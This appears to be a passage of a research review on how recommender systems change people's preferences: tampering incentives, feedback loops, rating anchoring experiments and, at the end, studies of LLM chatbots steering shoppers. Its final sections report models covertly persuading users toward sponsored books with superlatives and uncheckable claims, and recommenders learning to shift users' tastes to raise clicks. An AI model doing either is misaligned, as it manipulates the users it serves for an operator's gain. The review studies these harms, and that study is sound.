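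Surprisingly, tampering earned few extra clicks. A crude rule that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most-clicked source earned about as many. So a company might be able to give up tampering without losing many clicks, at least under conditions like the model's. But repeated training kept producing the tampering strategy, and an engineer who looked only at total clicks would have had no reason to suspect it.

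The three-stage strategy depends on the assumption that opposing articles make partisans more partisan. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this assumption on research into social media users, and they describe their version of it as greatly simplified. If opposing articles had no such effect, showing them would waste a quarter of the session.

### Forecasting a shift and penalising it

Carroll and colleagues wanted operators to be able to estimate how a recommender would affect people's preferences before releasing it. This is difficult because a company's records contain the lists it showed and the items people picked, but not their preferences.

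Users' true preferences are not observed, so the method infers them from choices by assuming a rule for how people choose. The chance of picking an item $x$ from a list is proportional to how common such items are in the list, multiplied by $e^{\beta x^{T}u}$, where $u$ is the user's current preference and $\beta$ measures how consistently the user follows it. A neural network takes a user's history and outputs a probability for each possible $u$. These probabilities and the choice rule together predict the user's next pick, and training adjusts the network to improve that prediction. The network thus learns which preferences would best explain the picks, and how those preferences tend to change after different lists.

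To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the software estimates a user's current preference from their real history. It then simulates the user's pick from the new recommender's list and adds that pick to the history. Repeating these steps many times produces a range of possible futures for the user.

The researchers then needed a way to flag shifts that might be unwanted. They didn't try to define a bad shift. They listed a few that they considered fairly safe and measured the distance from those. One safe case is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the shift under a random recommender, which they call the natural shift. The distance is

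$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{T}u_t-x_t^{T}u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the item the user picks under the new recommender, $u_t$ is the preference the user has by then, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the preference they would have had in the safe case. In other words, it measures how much less engaging these items would have been to the person the user would otherwise have become.

The measured distance depends heavily on the choice of safe case. In the news example, the changed user would be expected to engage with ten sensational stories 7.5 times, compared with 4.0 times for the user at the start, so the distance from the initial preference is 3.5. But a random recommender would show sensational news about half the time and create much of the same taste. After ten rounds with it, a user would engage with these stories about 6.2 times, so the distance from the natural shift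 is only 1.3. Deciding which comparison is right requires a moral judgment.

Finally, the method includes the distance in the ranking objective. The recommender maximises a weighted sum of engagement under the user's current, initial and natural preferences. This penalises leaving the trusted region but doesn't forbid it. In the example, with equal weights, always showing sensational news scores 7.5 + 4.0 + 6.2 = 17.7 and always showing dry news scores 15.0, so the penalty would not protect this reader.

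It worked better in the researchers' own simulation, which represented each preference as a direction on a circle and started users near 130 degrees. Users behaved more predictably when their preferences were around 80 degrees and, especially, around 270, which gave a recommender an incentive to move them there. The network learned from 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. The table gives the average session total for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

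| Recommender | Engagement under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and drove users into one small region of the circle. Judged by their original preferences, the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to both safe cases. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%, which a company would probably not consider slight.

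A real company would have to rely on the learned model of its users, which gave mixed results. Carroll and colleagues trained a long-horizon recommender inside that model, without the penalty, and added up its three scores. The model estimated the total at 7.17, but the true value was 3.36. For the penalised recommender, the estimate was 15.15 and the true value 15.52. The model correctly identified the worse recommender but greatly underestimated how bad it was. This error is dangerous because the model is least reliable for the recommender that most needs checking.

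The researchers acknowledge that they built several assumptions into the simulation. Their simulated users follow an economic theory in which people partly choose their preferences to suit what they expect to be offered. The researchers also designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would benefit from changing users' preferences. The forecasts also require a roughly correct rule for how users choose, although they remained fairly accurate when the researchers deliberately made that rule somewhat wrong.

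### Removing the reward for changing people

Carroll's penalty discourages change whatever the reason. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead propose giving the system no credit for rewards it earns by changing people. They call a user's preferences "delicate", meaning that desirable preferences are hard to specify and that deliberately influencing preferences can easily do harm.

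In a simple example, a robot must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, beside a river. Under a standard objective, the robot pushes the person into the water and takes the short way. Under a path-specific objective, it calculates its rewards as though the person would stay put whatever it did. Pushing then gains it nothing, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way, because it can still respond to changes that it has no incentive to cause.

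For a recommender, the method scores each action by its effect on engagement, leaving out any effect that comes from changing the user's preferences. The designer separately chooses which preferences to use in the calculation, by simulating how they would develop under a trusted recommender, assuming a rule for how they develop, or freezing them at their current value. Freezing them works well in the news example. The system then values ten sensational stories at 4.0 and ten dry ones at 5.0, so it shows dry news however far ahead it plans.

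But suppose that two exploratory showings have already raised the user's interest to 0.6. The system now freezes the preference at 0.6 and shows sensational news from then on. It treats a change it caused by accident the same as one caused by the user's friends. Removing the incentive therefore doesn't stop the myopic feedback loop. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives safety only where preferences are stable, meaning that actions not chosen to change them seldom do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think critically among many competing influences, but they don't test this hypothesis.

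In the news simulation from Krueger and colleagues, all three ways of filling in preferences slowed the drift, but none stopped it. None meaningfully reduced accuracy, and each added less than 15% to training time. Even a recommender that picked at random caused some drift, because the simulated readers always grew more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender caused more drift because it showed readers the same topics more often.

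In practice, experiments generally can't separate the effect recommendations have by changing preferences from their other effects beyond a single step. An operator would need a simulator of its users or further assumptions about them, and so would face the same problem as Carroll and colleagues.

### Feedback loops in ordinary recommenders

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked at Facebook, studied a matrix factorisation system that does not plan ahead in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*. The system gives each item a score $s=u^{T}x$, where the vector $u$ represents the user and $x$ represents the item, and converts the score into a predicted chance $\sigma(s)$ that the user will like the item. It picks items at random, favouring those with high scores, and then updates $u$ based on the user's response.

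The user's true chance of liking the item is

$$\pi(x)=\sigma(s)+\gamma\,\alpha\,r(s),\qquad r(s)=K s\,e^{-s^2}$$

Here $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how sensitive the user is to recommendations, $\alpha$ keeps the result between 0 and 1, and $K$ is about 2.33. The drift function $r$ is positive for items with positive scores and negative for the rest. It is largest for moderate scores, on the assumption that people with firm opinions have less room to change them.

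For an item with a score of 1 and a user with $\gamma=0.5$, the system predicts a 73% chance of a like, but the true chance is 85%. The item gets more likes than predicted, so the system raises the score. Once the prediction reaches 85%, the true chance has risen to 86%, and the gap keeps shrinking but never closes. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, only a user with no preferences at all stays unchanged, and any other user's preference vector gets longer at every step. In their simulations, the average chance of a like moved towards 100% for items the user was inclined to like and towards zero for the others. This happened both with artificial items and with starting preferences taken from real ratings of films and songs.

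The proof is sound, but its result depends almost entirely on the assumption, which defines the user's true liking as the system's own prediction plus a push in the same direction. Under that definition, the system's prediction can never match the user's true liking. If the push wore off or changed sign after many showings, the proof would no longer apply.

The simulations are more informative about rare material. They included a category of problematic items that made up between 0.1% and 1% of the catalogue, and a user whose tastes leaned towards it. The user's chance of seeing a problematic item kept rising, however rare those items were. This happened because the user liked acceptable items that resembled the problematic ones, and liking them shifted the scores in favour of the problematic ones. Making the system learn more slowly from each response reduced the narrowing.

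They also ran a three-week test on Facebook's video recommender, with 37,000 users in each group, all people for whom at least a quarter of the videos shown were borderline nudity. Multiplying the scores of such videos by 0.1 reduced how many the users saw, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This suggests the system had been showing them more of these videos than they wanted. The test didn't measure users' preferences, so it doesn't show that their taste for such videos had grown.

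### One rule for drifting tastes

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a simpler rule that makes it possible to calculate the path of a user's taste exactly. The user's preference $u_t$ and each item $x_t$ are arrows of length 1, and the user's liking for the item is $u_t^{T}x_t$, which runs from −1 to 1. After each recommendation,

$$\tilde u_{t+1}=u_t+\eta\,(u_t^{T}x_t)\,x_t,\qquad u_{t+1}=\frac{\tilde u_{t+1}}{\lVert\tilde u_{t+1}\rVert}$$

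The number $\eta$ is the step size, and the division restores the arrow to length 1. The preference moves towards an item the user likes and away from one the user dislikes, because the bracket is negative for a disliked item. Psychologists call this biased assimilation.

Suppose the system recommends the same item every time, and call the liking after $t$ showings $a_t$. Then

$$\frac{1}{a_t^{2}}-1=\frac{1}{(1+\eta)^{2t}}\left(\frac{1}{a_0^{2}}-1\right)$$

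With $\eta=0.1$, a user who starts with a mild liking of 0.40 reaches 0.75 after ten showings and 0.95 after twenty. A user who starts at −0.40 reaches −0.75 and −0.95 after the same numbers of showings. Every user's preferences eventually align with the item or its opposite, unless the user starts exactly neutral.

This makes the task almost trivial for a recommender that maximises liking, because it only has to find something the user likes a little and repeat it until they love it. High ratings would therefore be poor evidence that it had identified the user's original tastes. People can also move apart without personalisation. In earlier work by Hązła and colleagues, where the rule comes from, everyone sees the same randomly chosen content, and the population still splits between two poles.

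Dean and Morgenstern then change the recommender's goal to keeping the user's preference where it started. The recommender does this by mixing items so that their effects on the preference cancel out. If someone's taste lies exactly halfway between comedy and drama, showing equal amounts of each pulls them equally in both directions. The recommender can do this approximately for any user if the catalogue is varied enough. But it first has to learn the starting preference, and each recommendation it makes to learn it shifts the preference a little.

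Some users may become harder to move over time, and how far they eventually shift depends on how quickly this resistance builds. The paper covers the case in which the step shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The user still converges on the item, because the small steps keep adding up. If each showing instead moved the user half as much as the one before, starting from $\eta=0.1$, a user who began at 0.40 would stop at about 0.47, however many times the system repeated the item.

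### Learning what one likes

People's consumption can narrow without any change in their tastes. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019), by Aridor, Goncalves and Sikdar, simulates users who don't know how much they will like an item and judge it by its similarity to other items. Even without a recommender, they consume increasingly similar things, presumably because items close to old favourites seem least risky. Recommendations make each person's consumption more varied, but they also make different people's consumption more alike. A platform could therefore report that its recommender had increased or reduced variety, depending on which effect it measured.

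*How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models how a platform can exploit this kind of learning. A monopolist platform chooses one bundle of goods and offers it in two successive periods. Consumers have fixed tastes but discover them only by trying things, so what they learn in the first period changes how much they value the goods, and therefore what the platform can earn, in the second. If people start out too pessimistic about the goods, the platform gains from teaching them, and its best bundle favours popular items. If they start out too optimistic, learning more would disappoint them, so the platform earns more from a bundle that teaches them little.

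Other influences shift preferences at the same time as recommenders, but in a model with only a recommender and a user, any change has to come from the recommender. In *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*, Di Matteo and Sacco (2026) ask why some countries' music markets stay diverse while others settle on formulaic songs. Their model combines exposure, recommendation algorithms, social influence and the institutions that decide what gets heard.

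### Users who get bored

The assumption that exposure raises liking has a long history in psychology, where it is called the mere-exposure effect. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) describes a demonstration from 1968 in which a person completely covered by a black bag attended a university course. The other students were hostile at first and later became friendly. The paper pairs mere exposure with hedonic adaptation, the tendency to get used to pleasant things, which can reduce liking.

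Repeated exposure seems to raise liking at first and then lower it. *Ex2Vec* (2023), a study of repeated music listening, criticises models that only move a user's taste towards whatever they have just heard, because these models leave out saturation. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) cites a review by Chmiel and Schubert in which 50 of 57 studies of music preference fitted an inverted U. This is weaker evidence for the full curve than it appears, because the 50 include studies that fitted only one side of it, where liking only rose or only fell.

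The economist Samsun Knight has developed a model of recommendation that includes boredom. It was published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026, and Knight summarises it in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*. In the model, listeners need some exposure to an unfamiliar style before they enjoy it, but too much exposure makes it stale. A curator, either software or a person, chooses what they hear to maximise engagement.

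Knight describes two ways this can go wrong. A curator may have a perfect model of the curve but plan over too short a period to use it, because companies test changes for weeks or months and a taste for a new genre can take years to form. Or the curator may mistake familiarity for quality, treating high engagement as evidence that a song is good and low engagement as evidence that it is bad, when its own past choices determined how familiar each song was. Its predictions can then become extremely accurate, because its choices keep creating the conditions that make those predictions true. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium.

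*Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in Knight's simulations, which were run 1,000 times, the curator that mistook familiarity for quality eventually stopped trying anything new. In a pattern called straddling, it played a good item until listeners were sick of it and a poor item just often enough to confirm that it was poor. It never learned that listeners would enjoy the good item again after a break. Adding a moderate amount of random error to the curator's predictions left listeners better off, because the errors gave them a break from old favourites and exposed them to unfamiliar styles. Too much error made things worse. *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (Salvador, 2026) points out that a platform could also add variety on purpose.

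Boredom changes the news example as well. Suppose the user's interest in sensational news peaks at 0.9 and then falls by 0.1 with each further showing. Ten showings now yield 6.5 instead of 7.5, still more than ten showings of dry news. Over twenty rounds, showing only sensational news yields 7.5 and showing only dry news yields 10. A system that switched to dry news after the tenth round would get 11.5, so it would still gain from changing the user, but not from showing one kind of news forever.

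Knight's favourite example is hip-hop, which many listeners found abrasive at first. Knight argues that an engagement-driven recommender in 1978 would have dropped it after poor results in a brief test. Hip-hop follows the same curve as the sensational news, starting below the alternative and overtaking it after a few showings. The worry about sensational news is that a far-sighted system will create a taste for it, whereas the worry about hip-hop is that a short-sighted system won't. The two cases are mathematically the same, so a rule against changing people's preferences would block both.

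### What data would have to settle

Several of these models could fit the same usage records. If a news service's readers click on sensational stories a little more often each month, their tastes may be drifting, as in Dean and Morgenstern's model, or they may have discovered something they would always have liked. Another possibility is that readers who prefer dry news have left.

An experiment could separate these explanations. The service would first let all readers sample both more and less sensational news, to rule out discovery, and then randomly assign them to see one or the other. Some months later, it would compare the groups on the same neutral selection of stories. It would have to follow the same readers, including those who stopped using the service. To test for boredom, it could withhold sensational stories for a while and see whether interest recovered.

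The size of the effect matters as much as its direction. If each showing in the news example raised interest by 0.01 instead of 0.1, a system would have to plan 22 rounds ahead instead of four for sensational news to be worthwhile. If interest also faded between showings, sensational news might never be worthwhile. None of the simulations based the increase per showing on measurements of real users.

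Testing for the incentive itself also requires comparing a long-horizon recommender with a myopic one, using the same catalogue and assigning users to each at random. A company could also search its records for the pattern that Kasirzadeh and Evans found, in which the system repeatedly shows people items it predicts they will ignore and later does unusually well with something else. Ordinary exploration also involves showing unpromising items, so the pattern would only be a reason to look more closely.

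Knight's model predicts that recommenders tuned for short-term engagement will bore people faster than human editors do. Knight proposes testing this by comparing algorithmic playlists with hand-made ones. Such a test could start now, but if tastes in music take years to form, it would have to run much longer than the few weeks or months platforms usually allow.

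## Laboratory experiments on predicted ratings and willingness to pay

Some film sites show a predicted rating beside each film and later ask viewers for their own. Researchers can raise or lower the prediction at random and test whether viewers' ratings shift in the same direction. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues asked people to rate films they had already rated. People who saw no prediction mostly repeated their earlier ratings. When people saw a prediction set one point above or below their earlier rating, their new ratings tended to move the same way.

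Cosley and colleagues found that people's ratings shifted towards the predicted ratings whether or not the predictions were accurate, but that users could detect systems that manipulated predictions. The participants were rating films from memory, so they may have relied on the predictions because they only half remembered their own opinions. Testing that explanation requires asking people for ratings just after they have watched something.

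### Rating a programme straight after watching it

Adomavicius, Bockstedt, Curley and Zhang did this in three experiments, published as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). The figures here come from an earlier workshop version, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011).

In the first experiment, 206 people watched at least 20 minutes of a sitcom episode that none of them had seen, and rated it from one to five stars. Before it started, some read that a recommender system predicted they would give it 4.5 stars, and others read that it predicted 1.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. The first group gave the episode 3.48 stars on average and the second gave it 2.78, while people who saw no prediction gave it 3.22. The gap between the first two groups was 0.71 standard deviations, which is fairly large.

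Other participants saw the prediction after watching the episode but before rating it. For them, the gap was 0.55 stars instead of 0.70, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the prediction had changed how people experienced the episode, it should have mattered more when they saw it first. The researchers concluded that the prediction probably affects people while they are forming their answer. If so, both groups may have enjoyed the episode equally and only reported it differently. But with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of timing.

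Other participants read that the system was in early development and that its prediction was tentative. Among them, the gap was only 0.25 stars, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers took this as evidence that the prediction's effect depends on how reliable people think the system is and isn't just a reaction to a number. That is plausible, but the difference between the two gaps could be chance. It is 0.45 stars, and the published averages and spreads imply a standard error of about 0.35.

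The second experiment used a real recommender. For each of 197 people, it chose a programme they hadn't seen and for which it predicted a middling rating. People who were shown a prediction inflated by 1.5 stars rated the programme 0.40 stars higher than the recommender had actually predicted, and those shown one deflated by 1.5 stars rated it 0.12 stars lower. People who saw the unaltered prediction gave almost the same average rating as people who saw none.

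The television experiments used only large distortions. To test smaller ones, the researchers had 61 people rate jokes, with predicted ratings shifted up or down by half a star, one star or one and a half stars. People's ratings moved in proportion to the shift, so even a small distortion had some effect. The correlation between the shift and a person's response averaged 0.37, but it ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across individuals.

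*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) puts the average effect at about 0.35 stars for each star of distortion. The two television experiments imply a smaller effect of about 0.2 stars. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one team, though the team has found the effect with films, television, songs and jokes.

### What people will pay for a song

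People lose nothing by giving a careless rating, so the same four researchers studied prices in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018). Across three experiments, 169 students named their own prices for digital songs, between 0 and 99 cents, and could buy them. In the first experiment, the star ratings were random, but the students believed that software had calculated them from their tastes. The second used real predictions with errors of up to 1.5 stars added. In both, students could choose whether to play a 30-second sample. The third used random ratings again, but everyone had to hear the sample before naming a price.

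The percentages below come from the researchers' article for general readers, *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems*, in MIT Sloan Management Review. The estimates in cents come from the online appendix to *Effects of Online Recommendations*.

| Stars shown | Listening | Rise in price offered per extra star | Estimate in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Optional | 12–17% | 3.5 |
| Real prediction plus error | Optional | 10–13% | 2.2 |
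| Random | Compulsory | 8–12% | 2.0 |

The often-quoted 12% to 17% therefore applies only to the first experiment. Among other summaries of the research, Carlson School of Management's *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015) says 10% to 15%, and the 2022 review says almost 20%. The 8% to 12% from the third experiment is the best evidence on whether a rating changes how much people value a song, because everyone had heard some of it. When listening is optional, a student can skip the sample and rely on the star rating as apparently useful information about the song. In a field experiment on a film site, Aridor, Gonçalves and Kluver also found that recommendations affect what people watch through their beliefs about the films.

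An extra star raised students' offers for a song by an estimated 12% to 17% in the first experiment and 8% to 12% in the third. The estimates suggest that typical offers were around 25 cents, so the increase in the first experiment was only 3 or 4 cents. Nobody could offer as much as a dollar, so we can't tell from these experiments whether a star would add the same percentage or the same number of cents at higher prices. If a student would normally offer a dollar, a fixed percentage would add 12 to 17 cents based on the first experiment and 8 to 12 cents based on the third. A fixed number of cents would add only 3.5 cents and 2 cents, respectively.

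Even a small rise in valuation can make a bad purchase look good. Suppose a shop charges a dollar for a song that the student values at 95 cents. An extra star raises that valuation by 8%, to about $1.03, and the student buys the song. The purchase produces 3 cents of consumer surplus by the new valuation, but a loss of 5 cents by the old one.

The students' own tastes also affected their offers. In the third experiment, offers rose by about 8.5 cents for each star of the system's genuine prediction, which students couldn't see, compared with 2 cents for each star of the random rating they were shown. The genuine prediction is an imperfect measure of liking, so taste probably had an even larger effect. But the random ratings affected offers for later songs about as much as for earlier ones, which suggests that students didn't learn to disregard them during the session.

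These results differ in one way from those of Ariely and colleagues, whose anchors moved all of a person's prices together. Here each song had its own star rating, so a student who would have offered 26 cents for one song and 25 for another could reverse that order if the second song got one more star. Predicted ratings can therefore change which of two similar items a person values more.

### Whether the change lasts

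Because the researchers assigned the distortions at random, the experiments show that the displayed ratings changed participants' own ratings and how much they offered to pay. They don't show that participants' tastes changed, because the effect may have been temporary and nobody rated or priced the same items later without the display.

The 2022 review says little research has looked at how long the effect lasts, and suggests testing delays between a day and a month. To test for a lasting change in valuation, the researchers could ask students to price the same songs a month later without showing the star ratings. To test for a change in taste, they would also need to let the students choose freely among new songs.

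The effect might well fade as people forget the predicted rating. It might also grow indirectly, if an inflated rating leads someone to buy a song and repeated listening makes them like it. Researchers can't tell from a single session which of these happens. A single session also gives people little chance to discover that a system is unreliable, whereas a subscriber who follows a system's advice for years has many chances. But a subscriber also sees far more predictions than any participant did, so a small effect from each could still matter.

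### How pollution gets into the data

Preference pollution matters because a recommender normally treats the rating someone gives after watching a film as independent evidence of how much they liked it. If the displayed prediction has changed that rating, the system is partly learning from its own output.

Suppose a viewer would give a film 3 stars if left alone, but the system predicts 4. If the prediction pulls the rating up by 0.35 stars, the viewer reports 3.35. The system then uses this inflated rating to make predictions for others, so the error can spread to people who never saw the original prediction. The system also looks more accurate than it is, because its measured error is 0.65 stars when the real error was 1. A seller could exploit this effect by getting the system to show inflated predictions, which could lead honest customers to submit higher ratings.

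In this example, pollution slows the correction of an error but doesn't make the error grow. If the system changed its prediction to 3.35 and asked again, the viewer would report about 3.12, and the next answer would be even closer to 3. Real systems are more complicated, because people usually rate a film once and the software combines their ratings with those of many other people. The 2022 review leaves open whether the errors build up or correct themselves over time.

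It is also uncertain how much accurate predictions influence people's ratings. If people move their ratings towards a prediction, the ratings should cluster more tightly around it when people can see it, but in the second television experiment they didn't. The standard deviation of the system's errors was 0.96 stars among people who saw the accurate prediction and 0.94 among those who saw none. With about 50 people in each group, though, a moderate effect would have been hard to detect.

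Displayed ratings seem to pollute users' later ratings, but placement alone may not. The 2022 review describes experiments in which a list of top recommendations had no discernible effect on later ratings unless it included explicit scores. The average rating from other users had about as much influence as a personalized predicted rating, and showing both had no more effect than showing one. So these findings apply most directly to shops and review sites that display scores, and much less to a feed like X's, which ranks posts without showing users predicted ratings.

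### Correcting the ratings and changing the display

*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) tested subtracting the bias from ratings after users had given them and found this "very problematic", most likely because the effect differs so much between users and between items. In the joke experiment, some people's ratings followed the distortion closely and a few people's moved slightly the other way, so subtracting the average effect from everyone would correct too little for the first group and make matters worse for the second. A later method, discussed in the 2022 review, assumes that people move towards past ratings that are close to an item's quality and away from those that are far from it. It improved predictions somewhat, but no experiment had confirmed that people behave this way.

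The alternative is to change what people see. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), by the same four researchers, compared seven ways of displaying predicted ratings for jokes. In one part, they raised or lowered real predictions by one star. They report the following gaps between the ratings people gave after seeing inflated and deflated predictions.

| Display | Gap in stars |
|---|---|
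| Precise number | 0.80 |
| Vague number | 0.77 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 |
| Precise graphic | 0.49 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 |
| Binary | 0.45 |

No display removed the effect. Making the prediction vague barely reduced the gap, but replacing numbers with a graphic, such as a bar, reduced it by more than a third. In a second experiment, the gap was between 0.70 and 0.79 stars when the prediction and the user's response were both numbers or both graphics, and between 0.49 and 0.55 stars when the formats differed. This suggests that graphics helped because translating a bar into a number takes more thought than copying a number. That can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in the song experiments, where people saw stars and answered in cents.

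Hiding the prediction when asking for a rating may not remove its influence. In the first television experiment, many participants saw the prediction only before the episode, and it still affected the rating they gave at least 20 minutes later. Not displaying predictions at all would avoid the problem, but users would lose information that may help them choose. A binary display keeps some of that information, but less than a number does. According to the 2022 review, it is unclear whether a system can keep the help that predictions give before a choice and remove their influence on the rating afterwards.

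Differences in how people use rating scales also produce bad data. *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (2023) analysed a randomised trial of a modified rating interface and found that it substantially improved how users rated items and made the resulting estimates of quality less inflated. That is encouraging for interface changes in general, although rating inflation and anchoring are different problems.

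### When cues change little and when they help

A rating can affect what people say about an item or offer to pay for it without affecting which item they pick. In a web experiment, participants listened to a small number of songs and downloaded the two they liked most. Some saw star ratings, recommendations or expert advice. These cues had no detectable effect on each song's share of the downloads, but cues that suggested other people were present made participants listen to, rate and download much more.

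This result is compatible with the pricing experiments. Adding 2 cents to an offer changes the order only when two songs are nearly equal. The participants chose from a list short enough to finish, and people who have heard every song on such a list probably have a clear favourite or two. Spotify users can't sample all of the thousands of unfamiliar songs available to them, so a rating could have much more influence on which ones they try.

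None of these experiments measured whether recommendations left people better off, which is hard to measure when a recommendation can change how much people value an item. Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026), in *Beyond the Stars*, avoided this difficulty by selling quizzes that paid money for correct answers. Each of their 2,279 participants started with £2.50. They could pay £1.70 to take one of two ten-question quizzes, earning 45p for each correct answer, or keep their money and count zeros instead. The quizzes were called only Blue and Yellow, so participants had little information on which to base their choice.

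In one version of the market, one quiz was easier for everybody. Thirty people entered each market one at a time and saw the average rating left by those before them. People in the second half of each market earned 14% more than people who saw no ratings. Among those who bought a quiz, the share choosing the easier one rose from 32% to 73%.

In the other version, one quiz suited people under 30 and the other suited people over 50. Ratings no longer raised average earnings, because they combined the opinions of people who needed different advice, but they did affect who earned more. For each additional star by which the younger people's quiz led in the ratings, younger participants earned £0.77 more. Older participants earned an estimated £0.19 less, though that figure is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but their model predicted the pattern.

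Showing each age group its own ratings solved much of the problem. Participants in the second half of these markets earned 13% more than those in the second half of the markets with ordinary ratings. An algorithm that recommended the quiz with the highest predicted earnings for each participant did about as well, and 91% of participants followed the recommendation. Hiding a quiz's ratings until it had five brought no improvement.

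The algorithm was better than separate ratings at matching people to the right quiz, but its well-matched buyers earned less. Bohren and colleagues suspect that it led some people to buy a quiz when they would have done better counting zeros. It was trained only on data from people who chose to take a quiz. Their follow-up check didn't confirm this explanation.

The algorithm helped because it aimed to maximise the participants' earnings. Bohren and colleagues did not test an algorithm that aimed to maximise the seller's profit, but participants saw only the tested algorithm's recommendation and could not check its reasoning. Competition between recommenders might protect buyers if they could recognise a better one. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested this by making people pay to choose between two algorithms. Participants were willing to pay for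 better recommendations but underestimated how much they would gain.

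## Experiments with chatbots that recommend sponsored products

People in the quiz markets saw a recommendation without any supporting argument. A chatbot can also generate arguments for what it recommends, which makes promotion harder to separate from advice. Shops and feeds usually put sponsored items in their own slots, which users can skip if they recognise them. In a chatbot, the same language model interprets the request, selects which products to mention and describes them. An operator can still keep advertisements in a separate box, as OpenAI promised to do in ChatGPT, but the technology doesn't require it.

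Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, use an invented conversation to illustrate the difference between a chatbot and an ordinary online shop. A shopper asks for a leather bag, and the assistant suggests a fabric one that costs slightly more. It asks whether the shopper carries a laptop, then offers a matching sleeve. When the shopper declines, it mentions good reviews and a discount, and the shopper gives in. An online shop could have shown the sleeve under "frequently bought together", but it couldn't have asked about the laptop or responded to the refusal.

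They also ran an early experiment in which participants discussed two products with an assistant built on GPT-4, then said which one they would buy. They instructed the assistant to steer some people subtly towards one product and the rest towards the other, without lying. By comparing the two groups, they estimated that about 36% of people would have chosen differently if the assistant had steered them the other way. About 61% of participants noticed that the assistant was trying to influence them. Steering still worked on those people, though less strongly. But the purchase was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by going along with the assistant.

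### Persuading readers to choose a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested persuasion with a large catalogue and a real reward. They recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read ebooks and asked each to choose one to receive. The catalogue held 5,495 well-regarded books with an average price of $7.40. Software randomly made a fifth of the books each person saw sponsored. (The researchers later found that they couldn't deliver the books, and paid people the price instead.)

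One group used an ordinary search page, which showed ten results at a time with two sponsored books at the top. The other four groups used a chatbot that found the five books closest to each request, one of them sponsored, and displayed them in a row. For the chat placement group, the sponsored book came first, but all five kept their catalogue descriptions. For the persuasion group, the model wrote the descriptions, with instructions to push the sponsored book strongly and never reveal that it was doing so.

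A fourth group faced equally strong persuasion, but the researchers warned them beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books. Each of those books also carried a "Sponsored" label. The fifth group's chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice. Each chatbot user got one of five models at random: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or one of two Chinese models, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2.

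| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Kept the book instead of taking $1 | Kept it after learning about the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chat, persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

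Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, so placement on the search page had little or no effect. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no clear difference either, but persuasion had a very large effect. It reduced the share of people who chose a book that wasn't sponsored from about 73% with chat placement to 39%, which means it redirected nearly half of those who would otherwise have chosen one. The researchers found no clear differences between the five models.

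The comparison with search probably understates the effect of placement. The search tool could only reorder the ten books within each page, so one-fifth of the books on every page were sponsored. A real shop can move a product from the fifth page to the first, or leave out a competitor. The experiment is therefore better evidence that persuasion works on people who can see all the options than that it is three times as powerful as commercial placement.

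### How the models argued

Salvi and colleagues then looked at what the models had written. They listed eleven tactics, six that promote a book and five that criticize one, and used three other language models to check all 1,207 conversations from the persuasion groups for them. They counted a tactic only if all three models found it.

Under open-ended persuasion, the models used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often when describing sponsored books than when describing other books. They also more often tied sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes (a gap of 65 points) and made claims about the books' acclaim that could not be checked against the catalogue (43 points). Claims that contradicted the catalogue were rare, with a gap of only 3 points.

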